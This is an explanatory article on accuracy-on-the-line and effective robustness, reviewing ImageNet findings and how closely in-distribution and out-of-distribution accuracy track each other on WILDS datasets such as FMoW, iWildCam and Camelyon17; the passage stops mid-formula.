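# Accuracy on the line and effective robustness of pretrained models on the WILDS datasets

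## What do "accuracy on the line" and "effective robustness" mean, and what is WILDS?

Accuracy on the line is an empirical pattern in machine learning. When researchers plot many image classifiers' accuracy on data like their training data against their accuracy on data from a changed setting, the points often fall close to a single straight line. Researchers call a model above that line effectively robust, because it does better in the new setting than its ordinary accuracy would predict. Both ideas were developed largely on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs that was long the standard test of image classification. WILDS is a collection of datasets from hospitals, wildlife cameras, satellites and other real-world sources, which lets researchers test the same ideas in more practical settings.

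### Two test sets, one point per model

A classifier learns from labeled examples, and its developers test it on examples held back from training. Its accuracy on held-out examples from the same sources as the training data is called in-distribution (ID) accuracy. A hospital that buys a tumor detector, however, wants to know how accurate it is on slides stained and scanned by the hospital's own laboratory. Accuracy on data from sources or conditions absent from training is called out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, and the difference between the two kinds of data is called a distribution shift.

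In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained models on the same training data while varying almost everything else, including the architecture, optimization algorithm, random seed and number of training examples. They tested each model on one ID and one OOD test set, then plotted it as a point with ID accuracy on the horizontal axis and OOD accuracy on the vertical axis. Their experiments covered more than 3,000 models, from old methods such as nearest neighbors to large neural networks.

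The plots often show the points in a thin, straight band below the diagonal, where the two accuracies are equal. A model's OOD accuracy can then be predicted quite closely from its ID accuracy, even though the two are far apart. If the shift didn't lower any model's accuracy, the points would lie on the diagonal, and if it affected different models in unrelated ways, they would form a cloud.

These terms are less clear for pretrained models, which learn from a large general dataset before being applied to the task. A model pretrained on a billion web photographs may already have learned from images resembling those in either test set. Miller and colleagues still use "ID" for the task's own training distribution, regardless of the pretraining data. For a model never trained on the task, the label is little more than a convention.

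### The probit scale and the baseline trend

Accuracy cannot go above 100%, so a straight line through raw percentages cannot fit everywhere. The usual remedy is to stretch both axes with the probit transform, Φ⁻¹, which is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function Φ. Φ(z) is the share of the bell curve that lies below z, and Φ⁻¹ takes a share and returns the corresponding z. An accuracy of 50% becomes 0, 84.1% becomes 1 and 97.7% becomes 2.

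The probit scale gives more room to gains at high accuracy. A gain from 50% to 55% covers 0.13 units, while one from 90% to 95% covers 0.36. That seems reasonable, since the first removes a tenth of the errors and the second removes half. Some researchers instead use the logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which has a similar shape. Miller and colleagues found that the linear fits were substantially more precise with either transform than with raw accuracies.

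A straight line on the probit scale gives the baseline trend:

OOD = Φ(a · Φ⁻¹(ID) + b)

The slope a is how much probit-scaled OOD accuracy rises for each unit increase in probit-scaled ID accuracy. The offset b moves the whole line up or down. When a = 1 and b = 0, the line is the diagonal, where OOD accuracy equals ID accuracy.

The values of a and b depend on which models the line is fitted to, so the same model might sit above the line from one reference set and on the line from another. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, fitted their lines (on the logit scale) to 78 "standard" models, trained only on the usual 1,000-class ImageNet training set and without any technique aimed at robustness. They note that on other shifts the baseline may follow another trend, or may depend on properties besides ID accuracy,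 such as the architecture.

### Effective robustness and relative robustness

The same paper introduced effective robustness to address a problem in how researchers had compared models. Suppose one model scores 80% ID and 75% OOD, and another scores 90% ID and 76% OOD. The second model's OOD accuracy is one point higher, but its accuracy drops 14 points under the shift, while the first model's drops only 5. ID accuracy is a confounder because a better classifier usually does better on both ID and OOD data, which hides anything distinctive about how it handles the shift.

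The remedy is to subtract what the baseline trend predicts. Writing β for the trend, the effective robustness ρ of a model f is

ρ(f) = OOD accuracy of f − β(ID accuracy of f)

An ordinary model has ρ near zero. A model above the line has positive ρ, in percentage points.

Here is an invented example, with a = 0.9 and b = −0.2. For the model at 80% ID:

1. Φ⁻¹(0.80) is about 0.842.
2. Multiplying by 0.9 and subtracting 0.2 gives about 0.557.
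3. Φ(0.557) is about 0.711, so the trend predicts 71.1% OOD.

The model scores 75%, so it has about 3.9 points of effective robustness. The trend predicts 83.0% for the model with 90% ID accuracy, but that model scores 76%, 7.0 points below the line.

The simple drop from ID to OOD accuracy doesn't separate robustness from accuracy, because ordinary models lose less as they become more accurate. In this example, a model on the trend line drops 8.9 points at 80% ID accuracy and 7.0 points at 90%. Judged by the drop alone, the second model would seem more robust, even though both follow the same trend.

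Comparing effective robustness in percentage points between an easy dataset and a hard one takes some care, because the same gap in probit units equals fewer points when accuracy is close to 100%. A model that sits 0.1 probit units above the line gains about 3.3 points if the line is near 71%, but only about 1 point if the line is near 95%.

Relative robustness, τ, is a model's OOD accuracy after some intervention minus its OOD accuracy before it. It can have the opposite sign from effective robustness. Suppose, in another invented example, that the developers of the 80% model made it from an ordinary model with 85% ID accuracy. On the trend above, the original model has 76.8% OOD accuracy. The intervention raised effective robustness by 3.9 points but lowered OOD accuracy by 1.8 points, so relative robustness is negative and the original model is the better choice in the new setting.

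This happens in practice. Taori and colleagues looked at versions of ResNet-50, a common neural network, trained to resist adversarial examples (images with tiny changes designed to fool a model). On a test of consistency between neighboring video frames, their effective robustness averaged 4.3 points and their relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. The opposite is also common. Replacing a weak model with a stronger ordinary one raises OOD accuracy and moves the point up along the line, so relative robustness is positive and effective robustness is zero. Taori and colleagues argue that a useful technique should improve both.

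### How the idea arose on ImageNet

Researchers first found the line while studying a different question. By 2019 they had tuned models against the same ImageNet test images for close to ten years, and they had reason to worry that the models had become good at those particular images. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set, ImageNetV2. They followed the original procedure as closely as they could, taking 10,000 photographs from the same website, Flickr, and from a similar period, and having crowd workers confirm the labels.

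Accuracy fell by roughly 11 to 14 points. One of the best models went from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, the network from 2012 that started the deep learning boom, went from 56.5% to 44.0%. If tuning against the old images had been the cause, recent models should have gained less on the new images than on the old ones. The fitted line had the opposite tilt:

new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2%

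Each additional percentage point of accuracy on the old test set came with slightly more than one point on the new one, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The linear fit was even better on the probit scale, across models whose accuracy on the old test set ranged from 21% to 83%.

Recht and colleagues attributed most of the drop to small differences in how crowd workers had selected images. To test how much selection could matter, they drew three correctly labeled versions of the new test set from the same pool, which differed in the share of workers who had picked the images. Average accuracy differed by about 14 points between the easiest and hardest versions, but a straight line fit the results well for all three. So a small change in how images are selected can move the line a long way while the relationship stays linear.

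Taori and colleagues then tested whether anything could move a model off the line. They ran 204 ImageNet models through 213 test conditions. Seven of these were natural shifts, which used real, unaltered photographs or video frames; most of the others applied synthetic damage such as noise or blur. On the natural shifts, the standard models again fell close to a line. R², the share of the variation that the line accounts for, was 1.00 on ImageNetV2, 0.95 on ObjectNet, a set of household objects in varied scenes, and 0.83 on frames from YouTube videos whose categories match ImageNet's poorly.

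Techniques that protected models against synthetic damage mostly left them on the line for natural shifts. Only training on more varied data helped on several natural shifts, and it helped unevenly. On ImageNetV2, a network trained on 11,000 classes of images had 2.1 points of effective robustness, several trained on a billion Instagram pictures had about 1.5, and one trained on 300 million images had −0.23. In the best case, extra data reduced the drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

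Training on more of the same data did not improve effective robustness. When Taori and colleagues cut the ImageNet training set by factors of up to 32, the resulting models were less accurate but stayed on the same line.

CLIP is a family of models from OpenAI that learn from images paired with text. To use one as a classifier, a person supplies the class names and the model picks the one that best matches the image. This is called zero-shot classification because the model needs no labeled examples of the task. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford et al., 2021) compared zero-shot CLIP models with existing ImageNet models on seven natural shifts. Taori and colleagues had used five of the seven datasets, and the other two held sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. All the CLIP models lay well above the trend. They shrank the gap between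 ImageNet accuracy and accuracy under shift by up to 75%, whereas earlier gains from extra data had been a point or two at best on ImageNetV2.

Radford and colleagues offer the natural explanation that a model trained on ImageNet can learn spurious correlations, which are links between a feature and a label that hold in that dataset but fail elsewhere. A model that has not trained on ImageNet has had no chance to learn the ones peculiar to it. They also note that CLIP differs in other ways, including the size and variety of its training data and its use of language, any of which might be responsible.

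The results of adapting CLIP to ImageNet fit the first explanation but are not conclusive. They fitted a simple classifier to CLIP's internal features using the ImageNet training set. ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points to 85.4%, while average accuracy under shift fell slightly. Among the shifted datasets, accuracy clearly rose only on ImageNetV2, the near-copy of ImageNet. It fell by 3.8 points on ObjectNet and by 4.7 on ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions. Almost all of the effective robustness disappeared. Training the classifier on only a few labeled examples per class preserved some of it, but less as the number of examples grew.

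Later work has narrowed down the possible causes of CLIP's robustness. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, trained CLIP-style models on ImageNet pictures with captions and ordinary classifiers on the same pictures. On most of the shifts, the two groups followed the same line, and neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP. Learning from language is therefore not enough by itself to explain the robustness, which makes the training data the most likely cause. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) suggests that some of CLIP's robustness to natural shifts may come from overlap between its training data and the test sets.

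Researchers disagree about the source of CLIP's advantage on ImageNet, but not really about its size. These test sets consist largely of everyday objects and animals, which are common in pictures on the web. If the advantage comes from training on a wide range of such pictures, it might well be smaller on microscope slides.

### What WILDS contains

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) presents ten datasets put together with help from specialists in the relevant fields. Each example has an input, a label and a domain, which records where the example came from, such as a hospital, camera or year. The paper treats the training and test data as mixtures of domains in different proportions. In some datasets the test domains are entirely new, such as a hospital that contributed no training data. In others the test domains also appear in training, and the aim is to measure accuracy on the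 domain where the model performs worst. Several datasets combine the two.

WILDS includes only datasets with a shift that occurs in real use and clearly lowers the performance of standard models. Each dataset also needed training data from several domains, so that methods could learn from the differences between them. Koh and colleagues left out several realistic shifts because the drop was small, including some between product categories on Amazon and between users on the review site Yelp. Because WILDS was selected this way, its average drop can't be used to estimate how much a typical change of setting lowers performance.

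The table shows five of the ten datasets. Its scores are the original baselines from Koh and colleagues, for models that were standard at the time and had ordinary training.

| Dataset | Task | What shifts | Metric | ID baseline (historical) | OOD baseline (historical) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | Assign a satellite image to one of 62 types of building or land use | Year: 2002–2013 in training, 2016–2018 in the OOD test; scores also compared across five world regions | Accuracy in the worst region | 58.3% | 32.3% |
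| iWildCam | Name the species in a camera-trap photo (182 classes, one of them "empty") | Camera trap | Macro F1 | 47.0 | 31.0 |
| Camelyon17 | Decide whether a patch of lymph-node tissue contains tumor | Hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% (validation set) | 70.3% |
| RxRx1 | Identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells in a microscope image received | Experimental batch | Accuracy | 35.9% | 29.9% |
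| Amazon reviews | Predict a rating of 1 to 5 stars from the text of a review | Reviewer | Accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile | 57.3% | 53.8% |

The ID column gives scores on held-out data from the training sources, which are needed for the scatter plot. (Camelyon17 has an ID validation set but no ID test set.) OOD scores may be lower simply because the new setting is harder, so Koh and colleagues prefer, where possible, to judge the damage from a shift with another comparison. They add some data from the test domains to training and measure how well a model then does on the OOD test. This raises worst-region accuracy on FMoW from 32.3% to 48.6% and accuracy on RxRx1 from 29.9% to 39.8%. Most of the gap between ID and OOD scores on those datasets therefore comes from the shift and could in principle be closed.

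On Amazon reviews, the headline gap in WILDS is 18.1 points, compared with 3.5 in the table. It compares average accuracy across all the new reviewers with accuracy for the reviewer at the 10th percentile. Most of that gap comes from differences between reviewers, and the move to unseen reviewers adds little.

The size of the performance drop depends heavily on the metric. Macro F1 is the F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) averaged over classes, so a rare species counts as much as the empty frames that make up about a third of iWildCam. The baseline's macro F1 falls by 16 points at new cameras, while its accuracy falls only from 75.7% to 71.6%. On FMoW, average accuracy falls from 59.7% to 53.0%, and accuracy in the worst region falls by 26 points. The worst region in the later images is Africa, where the same models had reached 69.1% on images from the training years. The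 formulas for the trend and for effective robustness work with any score between 0 and 1, but models that fall on a line under one metric may not under another.

OOD accuracy on Camelyon17 varies unusually widely with the random seed. When Koh and colleagues trained the same model ten times with different seeds, its OOD accuracy had a standard deviation of 6.4 points. They also deliberately chose the test hospital, picking the one out of five in the Netherlands whose slides looked most unlike the rest.

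Most of these baselines are already pretrained models. Koh and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet for FMoW, iWildCam and RxRx1, and from DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, for the Amazon reviews. They trained only the Camelyon17 network from scratch. Whether pretraining raises a model above the baseline on WILDS therefore depends on which models are used to draw the baseline.

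Koh and colleagues also tried three training methods that use the domain labels to make a model less dependent on where its data came from. These methods rarely beat ordinary training on the five datasets in the table. One of them, CORAL, penalizes differences between domains in the model's internal features. On iWildCam, its OOD macro F1 was slightly higher than that of ordinary training (32.8 against 31.0), while its ID score was lower (43.5 against 47.0). That looks like a small amount of effective robustness, but it could equally be noise, since CORAL's ID score had a standard deviation of 3.5 between runs. Telling which it is requires a baseline trend, which needs many more models than the handful that Koh and colleagues trained on each dataset. Miller and colleagues trained enough models the following year to plot the first such trends for WILDS.

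## On which WILDS datasets do the two accuracies follow a line?

The two accuracies follow a tight line on the satellite images of FMoW and a looser one on the camera-trap photos of iWildCam. The evidence for a line is weaker on the cell images of RxRx1, and the accuracies hardly follow a line on the tissue slides of Camelyon17. The main surveys did not cover the other six WILDS datasets, including the Amazon reviews.

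Most of the evidence comes from Miller and colleagues, who trained 592 models on FMoW, 461 on Camelyon17 and 197 on iWildCam. They fitted their main trend lines to 162 of the FMoW models and 129 of the iWildCam models.

### How the researchers varied the models

Miller and colleagues tested quite different kinds of model, because similar networks tend to make similar mistakes and a line through them would not be very informative. The neural networks ranged from early designs such as AlexNet to ResNets, DenseNets and architectures that other researchers had found by automated search. They also tested classical methods that work directly on pixel values, such as random forests (many decision trees that vote on the answer), nearest neighbors and logistic regression.

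The types of model tested differed between datasets. The FMoW tests included both neural networks and classical methods. The Camelyon17 tests included neural networks and "random features" models, which are simple classifiers on top of randomly generated image features. The iWildCam tests included only neural networks, in ten architectures.

They tested the effect of training choices most thoroughly on FMoW, with three families of model: a random forest, random features and ResNets. They changed three things:

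- **Hyperparameters**, the settings that a developer chooses before training. The forests had between 10 and 200 trees, and the ResNets had between 18 and 101 layers. Learning rates for the ResNets ran from 0.00001 to 10, and weight decay, a penalty on large weights, ran from 0.00001 to 100,000.
- **Training length.** They tested each ResNet after every one of its 70 passes through the training data.
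- **Amount of training data.** They trained on random subsets of 1,000 to 50,000 images, out of 76,863.

Many of these settings are ones no competent developer would use, which makes the test useful. If bad settings hurt OOD accuracy more than ID accuracy, or the reverse, the badly trained models should lie off the line.

### FMoW: a tight line

In all three tests, the models moved up or down the same line, with R² above 0.99 for average accuracy. So if a large network whose training was stopped early and a weaker model trained to the end had the same accuracy on satellite images from the training years, they also had about the same accuracy on later images.

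On FMoW, R² was 0.984 for the main set of 162 models, nearly as high as the 0.995 and 0.996 that Miller and colleagues found for CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2, both close copies of older test sets. FMoW is a much less artificial case, since its OOD images were simply taken later, when the world had changed.

The R² is high partly because the models' accuracies are spread widely, which raises R² even when the scatter around the line stays the same. The FMoW plot ranges from pretrained networks down to classical methods with little more than 10% accuracy (the researchers dropped anything below that as too noisy). A developer can't rely on the line to correctly rank two good networks whose accuracies are a point apart.

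Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, reused the neural networks from this collection and published the slopes and offsets. For FMoW they found

OOD = Φ(0.952 · Φ⁻¹(ID) − 0.163)

with an R² of 0.998. By this equation, a network with 40% ID accuracy should score 34.3% on the later images, and one with 60% should score 53.1%. Twenty extra points on images from the training years therefore come with about 19 extra points on later ones. The original baseline from Koh and colleagues is a useful check. It averaged 59.7% ID and 53.0% OOD, and the equation predicts 52.8%.

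### iWildCam: a looser line

For iWildCam, Miller and colleagues trained each of the ten architectures both from scratch and from weights pretrained on ImageNet. They tried four learning rates and three levels of weight decay. The ID test had 8,154 photos from the 243 training cameras, and the OOD test had 42,791 photos from 48 other cameras. They scored the networks by macro F1, as WILDS recommends.

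The pretrained networks and the networks trained from scratch followed different lines, so the researchers fitted them separately. R² was 0.881 for the 66 pretrained networks and 0.536 for the 63 trained from scratch. Both groups show a relationship, but the line leaves almost half of the variation unexplained for the networks trained from scratch.

Some of this scatter is probably measurement error. Many species appear in ten or fewer test photos, so a network's F1 scores on them are imprecise. With 182 equally weighted classes, getting one rare species entirely right instead of entirely wrong raises macro F1 by at least half a point, even if the test set has only two photos of it. Among the networks trained without weight decay, the error bars of all but one (AlexNet trained from scratch) reached the fitted line. The data are therefore compatible with a much tighter trend than the R² suggests,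 but the error bars are wide enough to be compatible with many other patterns too.

Wrong labels add a little more noise. People labeled each burst of frames as a whole, so some frames are labeled with an animal that had already left. The researchers tested only on frames labeled as empty and frames where MegaDetector, a program that finds animals in photos, was at least 95% confident it had found one. This raised R² by only 0.01 or 0.02.

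Training settings also mattered more than on FMoW. Pretrained networks fine-tuned with weight decay tended to lie above the line for those fine-tuned without it, which looks like a small amount of effective robustness. But the networks with the best macro F1, on both old and new cameras, used no weight decay.

On Camelyon17, R² was 0.40. Models with about 95% ID accuracy scored from about 50% (chance) to 95% at the new hospital.

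### What changes with the metric and the ID test set

The line fitted to a dataset depends on how researchers score the models and which images they count as in-distribution.

On FMoW, the choice of metric makes little difference to the fit. Miller and colleagues used two sets of later images, from 2013–2016 and from 2016–2018, and scored each by average accuracy and by accuracy in the worst of five world regions. R² was at least 0.98 in all four cases, so a model's average accuracy on the training years predicts even its accuracy in the region where it does worst. When they varied hyperparameters, training length and training data, R² was above 0.99 for the average and above 0.91 for the worst region. The somewhat weaker fit for the worst region is roughly what one would expect, since that score depends on fewer images.

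Worst-group accuracy may not always be this predictable. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) studied shifts that change the link between an example's source and its label, and found no strong correlation between ID and OOD worst-group accuracy. But it compared only five training runs with different random seeds. Such runs usually have similar ID scores, which makes a trend hard to detect, so this is weak evidence against a trend across more varied models.

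For iWildCam, Baek and colleagues used plain accuracy instead of macro F1 and found a slope of 0.700, an offset of −0.037 and an R² of 0.738. By their equation, a rise in ID accuracy from 60% to 80% comes with a rise in OOD accuracy from 55.6% to 71.0%. Rare species hardly affect plain accuracy, so if they were the only reason for the loose fit under macro F1, the fit here should have been tight. It was still loose, which suggests that networks differ in how well they generalize to new cameras. But Baek and colleagues fitted pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch together, on the grounds that both followed the same trend, whereas Miller and colleagues had found two trends under macro F1. If the two groups also follow different lines under plain accuracy, pooling them would itself lower R².

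The choice of ID test set had a larger effect. The first version of iWildCam divided photos from the training cameras at random between the training set and the ID test set. Camera traps take photos in bursts, so many test photos were near-copies of training photos taken moments before or after. The second version divides the photos by date, which keeps each burst in a single set. In both versions, the OOD test set comes from separate cameras.

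Miller and colleagues ran the experiment on both. The correlation was far weaker with the random split, and the points for pretrained networks formed a nearly vertical band, with high ID scores and widely varying OOD scores. This is likely because a network could do well on the ID test by recognizing scenes it had already seen, which doesn't help at a new camera. The two experiments also differed in image resolution and some training settings, but they were confident that the split was the main cause. The second version still has some near-copies, especially empty frames that the same camera took at similar times of day, and these may explain part of the remaining scatter.

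A missing line can mean that models respond to the shift in different ways or that the ID test is too easy. The difference matters to anyone who wants to use a line to judge robustness.

### A wider survey found several patterns

Wenzel, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues (2022) concluded in *Assaying Out-Of-Distribution Generalization in Transfer Learning* that lines are not the normal case, although Miller and colleagues had found them on most of the datasets they tried. They fine-tuned more than 31,000 networks and compared ID with OOD accuracy on 172 pairs of datasets, drawn from 36 datasets in ten tasks. Four of the ten tasks were from WILDS (FMoW, iWildCam, Camelyon17 and RxRx1).

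The researchers used nine network architectures, including convolutional networks and vision transformers, all pretrained on ImageNet. They varied the learning rate, the length of training and the data augmentation (random changes to the training images). They fine-tuned either the whole network or only its last layer, using the full training set, 100 examples per class or 10 per class.

They sorted the scatter plots into four typical shapes:

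- **A rising line**, where OOD accuracy clearly increases with ID accuracy.
- **A vertical line**, where models with almost the same ID accuracy, usually close to 100%, have very different OOD accuracy. Researchers call this underspecification, because the training data and the ID test don't determine how a model will behave elsewhere.
- **A horizontal line near zero**, where no model does well on the OOD data, however good it is on the ID data.
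- **A shapeless cloud**, where the two accuracies are barely related.

The shape depended mostly on the task. Nearly all the pairs in DomainNet and Office-Home, which contain everyday objects as photos, drawings and clip art, gave a clear rising trend. SVIRO, a set of computer-generated car interiors, almost always gave vertical lines. Wenzel and colleagues doubt that vertical lines appear only because the ID test is too easy to separate good networks from bad ones. If that were the reason, the same good networks should rank highest OOD on every dataset, but the order of the networks looked largely random from one pair to the next.

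They found a vertical line on Camelyon17 and clear relationships on the other three WILDS datasets. These results agree with the earlier ones on the three datasets that both groups tested, though the groups disagree about how common lines are in general.

The average scores of six of the nine architectures suggest that trends described as "clear" can vary in strength. On FMoW, the order of the six by ID accuracy is almost the same as their order by OOD accuracy, and the only two that change places are within about half a point of each other on both tests. On iWildCam, the order is less stable. EfficientNetV2, a convolutional network, averaged 67.5% at the old cameras and 61.7% at the new ones. gMLP, a network without convolutions, averaged 66.2% and 67.1%, so it was 1.3 points worse at the old cameras but 5.4 points better at the new ones.

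Another camera-trap dataset in the survey, Terra Incognita, produced only horizontal lines and clouds. As in iWildCam, a network has to name animals at a camera it has never seen. But Wenzel and colleagues fine-tuned each Terra Incognita network on photos from one location, while the iWildCam training set covers 243 cameras. A network trained on one background may not learn to recognize animals against others. If so, the variety of the training data affects whether a line appears, but the two datasets also differ in other ways, and nobody in this survey tested the explanation directly.

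Across all the tasks, ID accuracy was still the best predictor of OOD accuracy among measures that need only ID data. The rank correlation between the two averaged about 0.49. An average of 1 would mean that the networks ranked in the same order on both tests in every pair. Accuracy on another OOD dataset, when available, predicted OOD accuracy better.

Wenzel and colleagues never saw a falling trend, in which higher ID accuracy consistently goes with lower OOD accuracy, so they still advise developers to maximize ID accuracy. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) did find falling trends on several real datasets. They argue that other researchers can miss such trends by keeping only the models with the best ID accuracy, which excludes models with lower ID accuracy but higher OOD accuracy.

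This objection may partly apply to the large survey. Its researchers limited their training settings in advance to four combinations, chosen to include the best-performing models for each architecture. They also acknowledged that such trade-offs may exist, and suggested only that they are uncommon on test sets not designed to produce them. Together, the two papers make it reasonable to expect rising trends more often than falling ones, but not to assume a rising trend on an unchecked dataset.

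### RxRx1, the Amazon reviews and the remaining datasets

Two groups tested models on RxRx1, a dataset of cell images. Baek and colleagues trained 36 models with different architectures, optimizers and levels of weight decay. They described the correlation between ID and OOD accuracy as strong, a term they used in their main experiments only for an R² of at least 0.95.

Wenzel and colleagues also saw a clear relationship on RxRx1, but their networks were very poor at the task. The architectures averaged between about 2% and 10% ID accuracy, compared with 35.9% for the original WILDS baseline. Even 2% is well above chance with 1,139 classes, so these networks had learned something. But when networks get at least nine images in ten wrong, a trend among them may mostly reflect which ones have begun to learn the task. It therefore adds little to the evidence for a line among networks good enough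 to use, which comes mainly from the 36 models.

None of these surveys tested the Amazon reviews dataset in WILDS. Baek and colleagues report a strong linear trend on a different Amazon dataset, where models trained to answer questions about Wikipedia articles had to answer questions about Amazon product reviews. This shows that the two accuracies can follow a line on text as well as images, but it doesn't establish that they do when models predict star ratings.

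The surveys also leave out the WILDS datasets of online comments, molecules, computer code, wheat fields and poverty maps. For the poverty maps, a model predicts a number instead of a class, so researchers would need a score other than accuracy to look for a line.

The fits in the table below date from 2021 and 2022, and most of the models are convolutional networks or early vision transformers. R² is calculated on the probit scale, and a dash means the researchers gave no single slope in their text or tables.

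| Dataset | Models and OOD score | Strength of trend | Slope | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW | 162 networks and classical models, worst-region accuracy | R² = 0.984 | – | Miller and colleagues |
| FMoW | Networks only, average accuracy | R² = 0.998 | 0.952 | Baek and colleagues |
| iWildCam | 66 pretrained networks, macro F1 | R² = 0.881 | – | Miller and colleagues |
| iWildCam | 63 networks trained from scratch, macro F1 | R² = 0.536 | – | Miller and colleagues |
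| iWildCam | Both kinds of network together, accuracy | R² = 0.738 | 0.700 | Baek and colleagues |
| RxRx1 | 36 models, accuracy | Described as strong | – | Baek and colleagues |
| RxRx1 | Pretrained networks with very low accuracy | Clear by eye | – | Wenzel and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | Networks and random features, accuracy | R² = 0.40 | – | Miller and colleagues |
| Camelyon17 | Networks only, accuracy | R² = 0.263 | 0.373 | Baek and colleagues |
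| Amazon reviews and the five other datasets | – | Not covered by these studies | – | – |

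## Why does the line break on the Camelyon17 tissue slides?

The line probably breaks mainly because stain color differs between hospitals. Networks trained on Camelyon17 learn to use the colors of the training hospitals' slides, which works on other patches from those slides but fails unpredictably at a hospital whose slides look different. When researchers correct for color, most of the drop in accuracy disappears, and so does most of the variation between networks. The small number of hospitals and slides in the dataset probably makes the problem worse.

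### The task and the hospitals

Pathologists check whether breast cancer has spread by examining thin slices of lymph node under a microscope. A laboratory first stains each slice with hematoxylin, which turns cell nuclei blue or purple, and eosin, which turns most of the rest pink. The exact shades depend on the dyes, the staining procedure and the scanner. According to *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026), three of the five Camelyon17 hospitals used the same scanner, and the other two each used a different type.

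Koh and colleagues cut the scanned slides into patches of 96 by 96 pixels. A model predicts whether the central 32 by 32 pixels of each patch contain any tumor. Half the patches in each set contain tumor there, so guessing scores 50%.

| Set | Hospitals | Slides | Patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Three | 30 | 302,436 |
| ID validation | The same three | The same 30 | 33,560 |
| OOD validation | A fourth | 10 | 34,904 |
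| OOD test | A fifth | 10 | 85,054 |

The ID validation set is an easy test because its patches come from the same slides as the training patches, and many overlap with training patches. Koh and colleagues took a patch every 32 pixels, so two neighboring patches share two thirds of their area. ID accuracy on Camelyon17 therefore measures how well a network handles slides it has largely seen. The first version of iWildCam had the same weakness, and the line nearly disappeared there too.

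### Similar ID accuracy, very different OOD accuracy

The clearest example of the pattern comes from *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026), which trained a small ResNet on data from the three training hospitals with five random seeds. It measured AUC, the probability that a network gives a random tumor patch a higher score than a random normal patch. AUC was a near-perfect 0.998 or so on ID data, but at a held-out hospital it averaged 0.754, with a standard deviation of 0.059 between seeds. AUC doesn't depend on where a developer sets the cutoff between "tumor" and "normal", so the drop means the networks scored normal patches above tumor patches more often, and a badly placed cutoff can't explain it.

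The original WILDS baselines vary in the same way. The standard deviation between seeds was 6.4 points at the test hospital, 5.2 points on ID validation and 3.1 points at the validation hospital, where accuracy averaged 84.9%. ID accuracy may have varied surprisingly widely because Koh and colleagues stopped each training run when accuracy at the validation hospital was highest, which could have been before some networks had fully learned the training slides. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) trained the same kind of network but chose the stopping point by ID accuracy. It reached 96.6% on ID validation, compared with 78.7% and 67.3% at the two held-out hospitals.

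Difficulty alone doesn't explain the low accuracy on the test patches. When Koh and colleagues moved one of the test hospital's ten slides into the training set, average accuracy on the other nine rose from 71.0% to 82.9%. The standard deviation across seeds also rose, from 6.3 to 9.8 points, so the added slide helped some networks much more than others.

Random seeds can't be the whole explanation for the missing line, though. Miller and colleagues trained each of their models ten times and plotted the averages, which should have removed most of the luck. R² hardly changed. They then tried several other changes:

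| Training | R², single runs | R², averages of ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| From scratch, trained to the end | 0.40 | 0.39 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best OOD validation accuracy | – | 0.46 |
| From scratch, stopped at the best ID validation accuracy | – | 0.77 |
| Pretrained on ImageNet, then fine-tuned | 0.05 | 0.14 |
| With random changes to stain color | 0.77 | 0.95 |

Architectures and training settings affect OOD accuracy in ways that ID accuracy doesn't capture. Pretraining on ImageNet made the relationship between ID and OOD accuracy even weaker. The two changes that helped most were stopping training based on ID accuracy and varying the stain color.

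### Is ID accuracy too close to its ceiling?

When nearly every model scores between 95% and 99%, ID accuracy varies so little that R² can be low even if ID and OOD accuracy are related. The easy ID set in Camelyon17 makes this worse, since networks that have learned quite different things score high on it.

But the ceiling can't be the main cause. Miller and colleagues found large differences in OOD accuracy across the whole range of ID accuracies, including among much weaker models. Their stain color experiment is stronger evidence. Varying the color gave all the models fairly high ID accuracy, which should have worsened the fit if the ceiling were the main cause. Instead, R² for single runs rose from 0.40 to 0.77. Miller and colleagues caution that the tight trend might not extend to models with low ID accuracy, because the experiment included none.

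### Few slides and few hospitals

The 85,054 patches in the test set come from only ten slides, all stained and scanned by one hospital, so they are not independent. If they were, random sampling would move a score of 70% by only about 0.16 points. *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark of pathology models, found that the tumor patches at each hospital are concentrated in two or three slides. If a network makes errors because of how one of those slides looks, it can get thousands of patches wrong at once.

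Miller and colleagues simulated this with photos of airplanes and cats. They made altered copies of a few images of each until the test set had 10,000 images, then tested a range of models on it. R² was 0.66 when the test set had very few distinct images and 0.94 when it had at least 100 per class. Repetition in the training set mattered much less, since R² was 0.89 even with only two distinct training images per class. This suggests that the small number of test slides accounts for some of the scatter on Camelyon17, but measuring how much would require labeled slides from more patients.

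The number of training hospitals could also matter because it affects how easily a network can separate useful features from irrelevant ones. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, divide the features that vary between hospitals into two kinds. Some help predict the label at every hospital. For example, the stage of a cancer affects what the tumor tissue looks like, and most patients at two of the training hospitals had an earlier stage (pN1), while nearly half of those at the third had a later one (pN2). Other features, such as the shade of the stain, have no reliable link with the label. With only three hospitals, the two kinds can easily be correlated by chance. If the hospital with more advanced cancer also has darker slides, a network can't learn from the training data which of the two matters.

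Gao and colleagues worked this out for linear regression with unlimited examples from each hospital. Let D be the number of training hospitals and p the number of features that vary between hospitals. When D is smaller than p, the expected OOD error, beyond what the best possible model would have, is at least

C · (1 − D/p)

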